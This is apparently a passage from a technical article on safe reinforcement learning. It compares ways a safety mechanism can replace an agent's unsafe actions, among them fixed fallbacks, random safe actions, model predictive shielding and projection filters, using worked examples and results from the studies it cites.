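The return lost is the discounted sum of the losses at each step. The losses are measured at the states the executed policy visits, which may be quite different from those an optimal policy would visit. No term is negative, because π takes only verified safe actions and V\* is the best that such actions can achieve. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) uses the same identity for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

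Some of these losses come from replacements, and the others from safe actions that the agent chose itself. Recovery regret covers only the replacements, and it includes the factor 1 − γ, so

return lost = RR / (1 − γ) + the discounted losses from the agent's own safe actions.

With γ = 0.9, a recovery regret of 0.4 means a lost return of 4. The return can still be low when recovery regret is zero if the agent chooses safe but poor actions.

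### An agent that always proposes notch 0

Suppose the robot's agent has stopped learning and proposes notch 0 every time it faces the obstacle. For simplicity, suppose also that it drives optimally once it is past the obstacle. The executed policy earns 8 if the mechanism always substitutes −3, and 4 if it always substitutes the nearest safe notch, +1.

If the mechanism substitutes braking, the robot earns 0 and stays where it is. The agent then proposes notch 0 again and the mechanism brakes again. This repeats forever, so the return is 0.

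With a uniform random choice, the robot also brakes sometimes, but it eventually draws a steering action. Let V be the return under this rule. Each of the five actions has probability 1/5, and braking leads back to the same situation one step later, which is worth 0.9V. So

V = (8 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 0.9V) / 5,

which gives 4.1V = 17, or V ≈ 4.15. This is slightly more than the nearest-notch rule earns.

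Braking does badly here even though its Q-value is high. If the agent acted optimally after braking once, it would turn hard left on the next step and earn 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. By that standard, braking is the second-best of the five actions, far ahead of +1, and costs only 8 − 7.2 = 0.8. But this agent does not turn left on the next step, so it incurs the same loss again and again:

0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9² × 0.8 + … = 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.

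The small losses add up to the entire return. The table shows this calculation for each rule. An override now counts as 1, one a step later counts as 0.9, and so on.

| Replacement | Average loss per override | Discounted number of overrides | Return lost | Return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left (−3) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Nearest safe notch (+1) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Random safe action | 3.16 | 1.22 | 3.85 | 4.15 |
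| Brake | 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Apart from hard left, braking has the smallest loss per override but the largest total loss. The replacement affects how many more overrides follow, and comparing Q-values misses this because they assume optimal behaviour afterwards.

A replacement can therefore be judged only together with the policy that follows it. The agent from the masking comparison, which proposed notch 0 only half the time, shows how much this matters. If the mechanism replaces notch 0 with braking, the robot goes hard left 20% of the time, takes +1 20% of the time and brakes 60% of the time, so

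V = 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.9V,

which gives V ≈ 5.22. The same calculation gives 5.00 for a random safe action and 4.84 for the nearest notch. Braking has moved from last place to first, because it now gives the agent another chance to propose hard left, whereas +1 commits the robot to the worse side. For an agent that only ever proposes notch 0 or hard left, braking beats the nearest notch as soon as more than one proposal in nine is hard left.

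What the agent does past the obstacle matters as well. Suppose it tended to get lost in the left passage and earned a return of only 1 there. Hard left would still have a Q-value of 8 and a recovery regret of zero, but the robot would earn more by taking +1. In the identity, the missing 7 would appear as losses from the agent's own later actions. (An agent that went on learning might stop proposing notch 0 altogether, and all of these figures would change.)

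### A robot arm that holds still

Holding still had a similar effect in an experiment by Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), reported in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*. A simulated robot arm had to carry an object past a battery, and the object could cause a short circuit if it came close to both terminals at once. OpenVLA, a neural network that the researchers did not train further, controlled the arm. They compared four replacements for rejected movements, with 192 matched runs for each. The table gives the results for one of their three rules for rejecting a movement. The other two produced a similar pattern.

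| Replacement | Task success | Runs with a hazard | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 44.8% | 26.9% | none |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Small correction (barrier projection) | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Small correction (sampled search) | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding still led to ten times as many overrides as retreating, and the arm succeeded about a third as often. An arm that holds still probably gets much the same observation at the next step, so the network is likely to output much the same movement. Retreating puts the arm somewhere new, where the network may output a different movement.

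The two small corrections did not succeed significantly more often than retreating, and they left significantly more hazards. Cao and colleagues attribute the hazards to the object staying close to the limit. A larger safety margin is worth having here because their mechanism looks only three steps ahead and cannot guarantee that an action it accepts is safe. In the steering example, the mechanism has verified all five actions as safe, so extra distance from the obstacle does not make the robot safer.

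In a second task, however, where the arm had to carry a bowl and a different version of the network was used, holding still succeeded as often as retreating, in 56.2% of runs under the same rejection rule. The mechanism overrode only 3.7% of steps when it held the arm still.

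## Fixed fallbacks and random safe actions, and why they leave out return

Designers usually choose the substitute action without considering the reward, as when they make a robot arm hold still after every rejected movement. Krasowski and colleagues surveyed the field and found two replacement rules in general use. The mechanism either hands control to a fallback controller or draws a safe action at random.

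### Any safe action will do

The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues store substitute actions in advance. Their algorithm finds the states from which the system can stay safe forever, then records one safe action for each pair of state and unsafe proposed action. The safety proof holds whichever safe action is recorded, so the program can record the first one it finds.

In the steering example, if the agent always proposes notch 0, a program that searches the table from the top finds hard left first, and the robot earns 8. A program that searches from the bottom finds braking first, and the robot earns 0. Both programs satisfy the same safety specification.

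The replacement rule matters only when at least two safe actions remain. The valve on the 100-litre water tank can only be open or closed, so when one setting is unsafe, the other is the only substitute.

A random rule draws a new safe action at every override, which gives the robot an expected return of 4.15, as calculated earlier. If the designers instead drew one of its five safe actions at random and used that one at every override, the expected return would be (8 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 0)/5 = 3.4. The whole difference arises because the fixed rule would repeat braking forever if braking were the action drawn.

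The random rule has an odd weakness, which is that its return depends on how the designers divided up the actions. Suppose they add notches at +1½ and +2½, with returns of 3.5 and 2.5. The obstacle, the robot and the best route are all the same as before, but there are now seven safe actions, and

V = (8 + 4 + 3.5 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 0.9V) / 7,

which gives V ≈ 3.77. The return has dropped because more of the draws now send the robot right.

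### Model predictive shielding

Unlike a stored action, a fallback controller can keep the system safe for as long as necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses one both to check the agent's actions and to replace them. Model predictive shielding checks only the state that the system is about to enter, whereas earlier shields had to establish safety for every state in advance, a computation that can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

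The method needs a deterministic model of how actions change the state, a fallback policy, and a set of resting states in which the fallback policy can keep the system safe forever. For the car near the cliff, a resting state is any position on firm ground with a speed of zero. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback policy can get from there to a resting state within a fixed number of steps without passing through an unsafe state. At every time step, the program does the following:

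1. It takes the agent's proposed action and computes the state that would result.
2. It simulates the fallback policy from that state.
3. If the simulation shows that the state is recoverable, the system executes the agent's action.
4. If not, the system executes the fallback policy's action for this one step.

The table follows the car from the first section, 34 metres from the edge and travelling at 20 metres per second. Its agent always proposes coasting, and its fallback policy brakes fully. Each row covers half a second.

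| Distance to edge | Speed | Distance left after coasting | Distance then needed to stop | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 m | 20 m/s | 24 m | 25 m | brake |
| 25 m | 16 m/s | 17 m | 16 m | coast |
| 17 m | 16 m/s | 9 m | 16 m | brake |
| 10 m | 12 m/s | 4 m | 9 m | brake |
| 5 m | 8 m/s | 1 m | 4 m | brake |
| 2 m | 4 m/s | 0 m | 1 m | brake |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | 1 m | 0 m | coast (the car stays put) |

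The fallback policy brakes for only one step, not until the car has stopped. Coasting is then safe again, so the agent can coast for half a second.

The safety proof works by induction. It shows that every state the system visits is recoverable, which is enough because a recoverable state is always a safe one. The system starts in a resting state, and resting states are recoverable by definition. Now suppose that the current state is recoverable. If the agent's action passes the check, the next state is recoverable, since this is exactly what the check tests. If the action fails, the system takes one step of the fallback policy. From a state where that policy needs five steps to reach rest, one step leads to a state where it needs four, so the next state is recoverable too. (A system already at rest stays in a resting state.)

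The proof holds for any agent, whether it is a neural network, a person or a random number generator. It also does not involve reward, and Bastani states that the combined policy must be safe but may be suboptimal.

In his experiment, a cart had to roll slowly to the right while keeping a pole upright. He trained the agent on runs of 200 steps. On runs of that length, the agent was always safe without a shield and travelled further than it did with one, so the shield reduced the reward and prevented no accidents. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded agent was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded agent remained safe 100% of the time.

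A third version, with a weaker fallback policy, earned the least reward. This policy could hold the pole steady near a resting state but could not bring it back from further away, so the shield had to keep the cart close to its resting states. For the full version, Bastani trained a recovery policy by reinforcement learning. The training signal measured only whether the cart had reached a resting state, or how close it was to one, and not how far it had travelled to the right.

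Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, extended the method to systems with random disturbances. Because each run can turn out differently, their program simulates the fallback controller many times, draws a box around the simulated positions at each step, and checks that the boxes stay within the safe region. The guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. They call the goals of the two controllers "qualitatively different". For example, if the agent is learning to make a robot run fast, the fallback controller's job is to bring it to a standstill.

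### Moving away from danger as hard as possible

Some mechanisms choose the safest action available. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, calculates for each state how far from failure the system could stay if it acted as safely as possible under the worst disturbances the designers allow for. When the system reaches the border of the safe set, the mechanism takes the action that keeps this distance as large as possible. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Jaime Fisac and colleagues argued in 2019 that this works better than projection in uncertain real-world conditions. However, the computation becomes infeasible for systems with more than about four state variables.

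For example, the car at 34 metres has safe actions other than full braking. If it slows by 1 metre per second every second, then after half a second it has 24.1 metres left and needs 23.8 to stop. If it brakes fully for that half second, it has 25 metres left and needs 16. If the road is wetter than the model assumes and the car needs 5% more distance to stop, it still has plenty of room after braking fully but goes over the edge after braking gently.

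A maximally safe fallback also lets more of the agent's actions through when the mechanism tests actions by simulating its fallback policy. At 55 metres from the cliff, a mechanism with a gentle-braking fallback blocked the car from coasting, although full braking could still have stopped the car in time. Softening the fallback for the passengers' comfort may therefore make it take over more often.

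*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds on this advantage by training two policies together. The task policy learns from the reward, and the fallback policy learns only from a penalty of 1 for entering an unsafe state. Normal discounting would give a late accident less weight than an early one, so the method counts all accidents equally. The policy with the lowest penalty is then the one least likely ever to have an accident.

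At time t, the system executes the task policy's action if taking it and then immediately switching to the fallback policy would keep the chance of an accident below a threshold εₜ. Otherwise, it executes the fallback policy's action. The thresholds for all time steps add up to at most ε, the total risk that the designers accept.

The safety proof works by adding up risks. Each time the task policy acts, its threshold covers the risk from that action and from everything the fallback policy does until the task policy acts again. The fallback policy must also be safe enough from the starting states. As with model predictive shielding, the proof holds for any task policy.

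When the environment's dynamics are known, RECREG can calculate the accident probabilities exactly. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this version with ProbShield, a method that divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. In theory, ProbShield preserves the best return available within the overall risk limit, but RECREG achieved a higher return on all four tasks.

| Task | Return with RECREG | Return with ProbShield |
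|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | −21.4 | −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb grid | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pac-Man | 0.995 | 0.966 |

They attribute the gap to ProbShield's action space, which grows with the number of actions and next states and is harder to optimise over. A replacement rule that ignores reward can thus still do well if it leaves the agent with an easier learning problem. (RECREG's lead on media streaming deserves some caution, because its measured safety there was 95.1% and the target was 96%.)

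### Fallback against random choice

Few studies directly compare a fallback with a random safe action. Krasowski and colleagues tested both on the inverted pendulum, where a reward closer to zero is better. With two of the learning algorithms, TD3 and DQN, both scored −0.07. With the discrete version of PPO, the random action scored −0.09 and the fallback −0.08, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

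The near-tie is weak evidence about the rules themselves, because the mechanism overrode these trained agents on a share of steps that rounds to zero. A replacement rule can't help or hurt an agent that is never overridden, so recovery regret is close to zero under any rule. Krasowski and colleagues write that it remains unclear how much the choice of rule matters, especially in more complex tasks.

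Krasowski and colleagues report that, in a 2023 study of an energy system by Glenn Ceusters and colleagues, a fallback led to better performance than random sampling. In that study, an agent using either rule also performed better at the start of training than an unprotected agent.

One likely reason is that a fallback for an energy system can itself be a decent controller. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) describes one for a house with a battery and an electric car. The safety layer normally makes the smallest correction that respects the limit on the house's grid connection. If a proposed action is extremely far from any feasible one, the battery switches to its self-consumption mode, which typically stores surplus solar power for later use. The house therefore keeps using its battery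 sensibly, whereas a robot that brakes in front of an obstacle makes no progress on its task. The system still runs the safety layer again to set the car's charging power, because charging at full power could trip the main circuit breaker.

The steering example suggests that neither rule is better in general. Braking gave a lower return than a random safe action when the agent always proposed notch 0, but a slightly higher return when the agent proposed it half the time. A fallback works well if it is useful in itself or if the agent soon proposes something better.

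### Why designers leave return out

The most basic reason is that the mechanism often exists before the reward does. Alshiekh and colleagues want to guarantee safety while the agent learns to optimise a performance measure that nobody knows in advance. In their water tank example, the heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the shield's model leaves energy out. Leaving out the reward keeps the model small and lets the same mechanism protect different controllers. For instance, the safety layer in the home energy system serves both a simple rule-based controller and the learning agent.

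This is a good reason to compute the *set* of safe actions without the reward, but the mechanism selects from that set later, while the system is running, when there is usually an agent with some estimate of which actions are worth more. A choice fixed in advance cannot use that estimate, and the model it is based on may not distinguish the relevant situations. For example, a shield's model could represent "obstacle ahead, slightly to the left" as a single state, wherever the goal is. Hard left may be the best substitute when the goal is on the left and the worst when it is on the right, so a single stored action cannot be the best choice in both cases.

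Speed is another reason. One verified action is enough to keep the system safe, and a mechanism with a fallback does not have to search for one. Model predictive shielding has a substitute ready before the agent proposes an action, since the proof guarantees that the fallback policy can take over from the current state. A car with a few milliseconds to react may not have time to check other actions.

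However, with the fallback in reserve, the mechanism can check other actions one by one until the deadline and then choose among those that passed. Bastani notes that designers can safely put a time limit on the check, as long as the program treats an unfinished check as a failure. The robot's mechanism has already rejected notch 0, so it has at most seven more actions to check. For a system with many continuous controls, it could check only a small sample, but a few verified alternatives may be enough to avoid a very poor fallback.

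Designers also have reason to distrust learned Q-values near dangerous states. The mechanism keeps the agent away from these states, so the agent has little experience of them and its estimates there may be badly wrong. Bastani's cart-pole agent became unsafe merely because the runs lasted longer than in training.

This is a reason to keep value estimates out of the safety check, but the mechanism can still use them to choose among actions that pass. Suppose it verifies several actions, executes the passing action with the highest estimated Q-value, and uses the fallback only if none passes. Every executed action has then either passed the check or come from the fallback policy. The induction proof covers both cases, so it still holds. This also follows because the proof holds for any agent, including one that combines the original agent and a program that replaces its unsafe proposals with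 the verified action that has the highest estimate.

The same reasoning applies to RECREG. The task policy could itself have proposed any action whose risk is below εₜ, and the proof already covers every such proposal. If the value estimates are wrong, the system loses return. For example, the robot might turn hard right for a return of 2 when it could have gotten 8, but it will not hit the obstacle.

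A value-based choice can still reduce the safety margin. RECREG's fallback policy is designed to minimize accident risk, while an action chosen for its value may take on more of the risk that the designers permit. If the model is slightly wrong, an action that barely passed the check is the first to fail. For example, gentle braking may not stop a car in time if the road is wetter than the model assumes. Designers can guard against this by requiring a larger margin in the check, then using value estimates to choose among the actions that pass.

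Finally, designers may expect the agent to adapt, because an agent that trains with the mechanism in place can treat overrides as part of its environment. If notch 0 always results in braking, the agent can learn that proposing notch 0 only makes it brake, and propose hard left instead. Learning algorithms can still converge, as they can with masking, but for replacement Alshiekh and colleagues also require that the probabilities of the substitute actions stay constant over time.

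That condition is perhaps the best argument for ignoring return during training. A fixed or random rule satisfies it easily. Value estimates change as the agent learns, so a rule based on them changes too, and the agent's environment keeps shifting.

Convergence, though, describes only long-run behaviour. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15 × 9 grid without hitting a wall or another moving robot. Agents that gave the shield a single proposal, and so got an arbitrary substitute whenever it was unsafe, settled on a suboptimal path. The only version to find the best path let the agent offer alternatives and did not penalise it for unsafe proposals. Many agents also have no chance to adapt. Bastani designed his method for policies that have finished training, which can repeat the same unsafe proposal indefinitely.

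### The car that pulled over

A fixed fallback can be harmful as well as unproductive. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which was its fallback, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. It told the US road safety regulator in its recall report that the fault was in its collision detection software, which could make a car pull over after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise changed the software so that its cars would stay still in such cases.

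Pulling over is usually a sensible default because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others, and staying put would be a poor default on a railway crossing. But neither manoeuvre is safe in every state, so a mechanism has to check its fallback against the current state, as it would any other action. That check can work only if the car's software has correct information about its surroundings, and this car's software did not detect that a person was underneath.

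A value estimate that missed the same danger would probably also have favoured pulling over, since that clears the lane and may let the car resume its trip sooner. The accident is therefore not an argument for giving more weight to return. Value estimates help only in choosing among actions that are actually safe.

### The language model that refuses

When a filter flags a chatbot's draft answer as harmful, the simplest substitute is a fixed refusal message. Like braking at the obstacle, refusing is always available and requires no search, but it does nothing for the user's task. If the user repeats the request, the system can refuse again without making any progress.

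*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) argues that refusal is not reliably safe once a language model acts in the world. If a model is driving a car, declining to give the next command does not stop the car. The paper proposes guardrails that predict where the model's outputs are leading and replace a risky output with a safe one, much as a safety filter does for a robot. Its experiments used simulated driving and online commerce, where the guardrails had to prevent failures such as collisions and bankruptcy. The filter from the first section that changed a chatbot's answer to specify a microwave-safe bowl uses the same idea.

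Developers can also train the model itself to give safe, helpful answers. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a form of training that rewards the most helpful answer within the company's safety rules. OpenAI's earlier training had mostly taught models either to comply fully or to refuse.

Correction is harder to justify for a chatbot than for the steering robot. The robot's mechanism can prove that hard left is safe, so value estimates can be used to select it without causing harm. No comparable model predicts what a reader will do with a rewritten answer about, for example, household chemicals, so a filter can only estimate whether that answer is harmless. If refusal is the only reply that the filter can reliably identify as harmless, there are no other verified safe actions to rank by estimated value.

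## The closest safe action

*Projection* executes the safe action closest to the agent's rejected proposal. Unlike a fixed fallback or a random draw, it takes account of what the agent was trying to do. The nearest-notch rule in the steering example is a projection. Engineers mostly use projection for continuous controls, such as a steering angle or a motor's power. Krasowski and colleagues list eight general-purpose projection methods, all with continuous actions.

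### A projection worked by hand

For a proposal a in state s, projection executes

ã = the action b in V(s) that minimises dist(a, b),

where V(s) is the set of verified safe actions and dist is some measure of distance. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the differences.

Suppose a machine has two motors and a power supply that can safely deliver 2 kilowatts in total. The agent proposes 2 kilowatts for the first motor and 1 for the second, or (2, 1) for short, which is 1 kilowatt too many. Any action that uses exactly 2 kilowatts has the form (1.5 + d, 0.5 − d) for some number d. Its squared distance from the proposal is

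(d − 0.5)² + (d + 0.5)² = 0.5 + 2d².

This is smallest when d = 0, and actions that use less than 2 kilowatts are further away, so projection executes (1.5, 0.5). Projection cuts both motors' power by the same amount, even if one motor matters far more to the task.

Projection cannot return an action when V(s) is empty. Zhang and colleagues trained a filter that approximates projection when a safe action exists and otherwise moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. After a hard push, their humanoid robot stops trying to stay balanced and falls away from a person standing nearby.

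### Constraints from a barrier function

To project, a mechanism needs a description of V(s) that a computer can search quickly. This often comes from a *control barrier function*, a function h(s) that is zero or more in a safe set and negative outside it. For the car near the cliff, h can be the distance to the edge minus the stopping distance. At 34 metres from the edge and 20 metres per second, h is 34 − 25 = 9 metres.

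In the version for discrete time steps, which Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) use in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, an action passes if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − c) · h(current state),

where c is a number above 0 and up to 1 that the designers choose. If h is at least zero now, the right-hand side is too, so h stays at least zero after every step. The constant c limits how much of its spare distance the car may use up in one step. With c = 1 it may use all of it, and with c = 0.5 only half.

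The agent proposes coasting, which would leave h at −1. The closest safe action is the gentlest braking that leaves enough spare distance after half a second.

| c | Spare distance required after this step | Braking that projection executes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 0.7 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 4.5 m | 4.2 m/s² |
| 0.2 | 7.2 m | 6.4 m/s² |

In many systems, the action has a linear effect on how fast h changes. The condition is then a linear inequality, like the limit on the two motors, and finding the closest action is a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve in well under a millisecond. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) derives a formula for the case of a single constraint. The formula adds a multiple of the direction in which the action raises h fastest to the proposal. For the motors, that direction is (−1, −1) and the multiple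 is 0.5.

Finding h is the hard part. The car's h came from a formula for stopping distance, but most systems have no such formula. Krasowski and colleagues note that moving obstacles make h harder to find.

### Constraints from a predicted plan

A *predictive safety filter* does not need a barrier function. It needs a model of the system, a known controller and a *safe end set* where that controller can take over, like the resting states in model predictive shielding. At every time step, the filter does the following:

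1. It takes the agent's proposed action.
2. It searches for a sequence of actions, say ten steps long, that keeps the system safe throughout and finishes in the safe end set.
3. Among all such sequences, it selects one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposal.
4. The system executes that first action, and the filter stores the rest as a backup plan.
5. If a later search finds nothing, the system follows the backup plan until it reaches the end set or a search succeeds.

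A new plan always exists if the first one did. After the system executes the first action of a ten-step plan, the remaining nine still lead to the end set, and adding one step of the known controller gives another ten-step plan. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) prove in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* that a new plan still exists when the model is slightly wrong, if the designers know a limit on its error.

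Model predictive shielding tries only one fallback policy. If that policy is gentle braking, it would not let the car coast at 55 metres. A predictive filter would let the car coast, because its search would find that the car could coast for half a second and then brake fully. However, the filter must optimise over a whole sequence of actions at every step.

### Why staying close might preserve return

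The argument for projection is that it stays close to the agent's proposal. If training has made the agent good at its task, the proposal probably suits the task, and an action that differs only slightly will probably have nearly the same effect. Projection can find such an action without the reward or any Q-values.

Some evidence supports this. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* describes a filter for robot arms that generates 100 random variations of the proposal and 100 actions from a policy trained for safety, then executes the acceptable candidate closest to the proposal. This gave an equal or higher success rate than executing the safety policy's own action in six of eight settings. The comparison shows that closeness beats maximum caution, but not that it beats a choice based on return. (In the benchmarks described earlier, projection ranked first with one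 learning algorithm and last with others.)

A simple inequality makes the argument precise. Suppose the Q-value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two actions. Mathematicians call such a function *Lipschitz continuous*. If the mechanism replaces proposal a with action b, then

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) ≤ L · dist(a, b).

If L is 5 and the mechanism moves the action by 0.1, the substitute action is worth at most 0.5 less than the action the agent proposed. The guarantee is therefore useful when the agent only slightly exceeds a limit.

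The inequality needs a Q-value for the unsafe proposal. In the steering example, that value could come from a network trained only on the task reward, with no collision penalty. Suppose this network gives notch 0 a value of 9 and the safe notches the returns in the steering table. The steepest change is the drop from 9 to 4 between notch 0 and notch +1, so L is 5.

| Substitute | Notches from the proposal | Largest loss the bound permits | Actual loss |
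|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| +2 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| +3 | 3 | 15 | 7 |
| −3 | 3 | 15 | 1 |

Projection selects +1, although hard left loses only 1, because it minimises the bound on the loss rather than the loss itself. The bound depends only on distance, so it is the same for a long move in a harmless direction as for an equally long move in a costly one. Projection therefore takes the action worth 4 over the one worth 8, even though this agent had proposed the action it estimated to be best.

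L is also likely to be large where a mechanism intervenes. Near an obstacle, a small change in steering can decide which side the robot passes on, and so how long its route will be. L would be much smaller on an open floor, where the robot could soon correct a small change, but a mechanism rarely needs to override anything there.

### Close by what measure?

"Closest" is undefined until the designers choose a distance. For the two motors, they could add up the absolute changes instead of their squares. Then (1.5, 0.5), (2, 0) and (1, 1) are all 1 kilowatt from the proposal, so the rule does not determine which one to execute.

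The choice of units also affects which action is closest. Suppose the robot's action consists of a steering setting and a speed, and the agent proposes notch 0 at 1 metre per second. Steering to notch +1 and braking to a stop each change one number by 1, so they are equally close. If the designers record speed in kilometres per hour, braking becomes a change of 3.6 and steering is closer. If they keep metres per second but record steering in degrees, with 10 degrees to a notch, steering becomes a change of 10 and braking is closer. For an agent that always proposes notch 0, the choice of units alone determines whether the return is 4 or 0.

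Projection has another problem when the wheel can turn smoothly. If the safe settings are −3 and everything from +1 to +3, projection changes a proposal of −1.1 to −3 and a proposal of −0.9 to +1. A small change in the agent's output can therefore send the robot to the other side of the obstacle.

Many discrete actions have no natural distance between them. A game character that is blocked from jumping could open a door or pick up a key instead, and neither is closer to jumping. Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to define a distance for such actions. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) allows any safe action as the substitute. It suggests the safe action with the highest Q-value when actions are discrete, and mentions projection as an alternative when they are continuous.

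Designers can also derive the distance from the Q-values. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (Lin and Xu, 2026) weights each direction by how sharply the Q-function curves along it. Suppose the proposal (2, 1) is the best action for the two motors, and the Q-value falls by 4 times the squared change in the first motor plus the squared change in the second. Ordinary projection to (1.5, 0.5) lowers the Q-value by 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25. If the distance also weights the squared change in the first motor by 4, the closest safe action is (1.8, 0.2), which lowers the Q-value by 4 × 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.8, the smallest loss possible for a safe action.

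The match is exact here because the Q-function is a simple upside-down bowl with its peak at the proposal. For other Q-functions, Lin and Xu prove a limit on how far their substitute can fall short of the best safe action, and a condition under which it beats ordinary projection. Their method keeps the problem as easy to solve as before, whereas maximising the Q-function directly can be too slow. But the curvature around a proposal describes only nearby actions, so it would not reveal that hard left, three notches away, is worth 8.

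### Living on the edge of the safe set

Projection moves an unsafe proposal only as far as it must, so the executed action lies on the boundary of V(s). Suppose the agent draws a steering setting evenly from between −0.5 and +1.5, and the nearest safe settings start at +1. Three quarters of its proposals are unsafe, and projection turns every one of them into exactly +1. During training, Krasowski and colleagues point out, the agent therefore tries actions on the boundary far more often than those inside it. (Because many proposals lead to one executed action, projection can also weaken the signal the agent learns from.)

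Choosing an action on the boundary of the safe set can also leave the agent with few safe actions on the next step. With c = 1, projection made the car brake at 0.7 metres per second per second, the least that was safe. Half a second later, the car had 24.1 metres left and needed 24.1 metres to stop, so its only safe action was an emergency stop at full braking. If it had braked at 4.2 at the start, it would have had 4.5 metres to spare and several safe actions.

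The smallest correction now can thus require larger ones later. The distance bound shows why this matters for return. If every proposal has the highest Q-value of all actions and the agent's own safe actions lose nothing, then adding up the losses step by step gives

return lost ≤ L · (discounted sum of all the distances moved).

Keeping the loss small calls for a small *total* distance, and minimising each step's distance separately does not achieve that.

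Autenrieb and colleagues measured the difference by simulating a small drone that had to fly past two spherical obstacles to reach a goal. They added up the squared distance between proposed and executed commands over 90 steps. They compared an ordinary barrier-function filter, a version that also uses a neural network's estimate of how much correction each state will require later, and a filter that plans 15 steps ahead. The table gives averages over 100 starting points.

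| Filter | Total correction | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Closest action at each step | 200.5 | 0.3 ms |
| With learned estimate of later corrections | 101.3 | 3.3 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 25 ms |

In one run, the agent's first command passed the safety check, so the ordinary filter executed it unchanged, while the filter with the learned estimate altered it slightly. By the end of the run, the filter with the learned estimate had made less than half as much total correction as the ordinary filter, and the drone had cleared the obstacles by at least 22 centimetres instead of 6. The barrier condition still applied to every action, so errors in the network's estimates could increase the corrections but could not make the modelled drone crash.

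This filter is no longer least restrictive, because it overrides some safe actions to avoid larger overrides later. It also minimises correction, which does not always maximise return. All the filters in this experiment brought the drone to its goal.

### Oscillation

If an agent keeps heading for the boundary, projection can make the system shake, which control engineers call *chattering*. The filter pushes the system back, the agent's next proposal is safe, and the system returns to the boundary, where the filter pushes it back again.

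Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues produced this oscillation with a real drone. The drone's controller tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, while the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 metres. With a predictive filter that minimised only the next correction, the drone oscillated near the limit by 16.3 centimetres on average, and its commands changed almost twelve times as sharply as they did without a filter.

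Their remedy keeps the same constraints, but the filter now simulates what the controller would propose over the next M steps and minimises the sum of all M corrections, giving later ones less weight. With M = 10, the oscillation fell to 3.6 centimetres.

| | Next correction only | Next ten corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with a noticeable correction (of 497) | 76 | 194 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
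| Overall size of corrections | 2.96 | 2.03 |

The better filter intervened two and a half times as often as the other, so judging the filters by which one intervened less would have favored the worse one. In simulations, looking ten steps ahead took about 60% more computing time. The method also requires a controller that the filter can simulate, so it can't be used with a human pilot.

Chattering can undermine safety as well as performance, because the safety guarantee depends on a model that engineers may not have tested against commands that change so quickly.

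### Optimal for some cost

One reply to these objections comes from *inverse optimality*. Normally an engineer chooses an objective function and looks for the controller that minimises it over time. In inverse optimality, the engineer starts with a controller and checks whether it already minimises a sensible objective function. If projection does, the rule may be less short-sighted than it looks.

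Krstic (2021) finds in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* that the standard barrier-function filter is optimal only moment by moment. Multiplying its correction by two or more gives a filter that is optimal over an unlimited future, for an objective that rewards both safety and closeness to the proposed action.

In his simplest example, the action is the speed at which a system moves towards an edge, and the barrier condition limits this speed to the remaining distance. Suppose the edge is 3 metres away and the agent proposes 5 metres per second. The standard filter subtracts 2 and executes 3 metres per second, while the doubled filter subtracts 4 and executes 1. If the agent proposes 9 metres per second, the standard filter still executes 3, but the doubled filter subtracts 12, so the system backs away from the edge at 3 metres per second.

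While the filter is overriding, it minimises an objective with three terms: how close the system ends up to the edge, how close it is along the way, and the squared difference between the executed and proposed speeds. The further the proposal exceeds the limit, the smaller the weight on the third term. Departing from the proposal is then penalised less, so a faster proposal leads to a harder push back.

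Krstic constructed this cost to fit the filter, and it does not include the task reward. If the agent has to fetch something from near the edge, backing away hinders the task. Almost any rule is optimal for some cost. The nearest-notch rule, for example, minimises the number of notches between the proposed action and its substitute.

Inverse optimality does not make a filter robust either. *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers* (2025) gives an example of an inverse optimal barrier-function filter that becomes unsafe if the system carries out its commands even slightly too weakly, and another that becomes unsafe if the system carries them out slightly too strongly.

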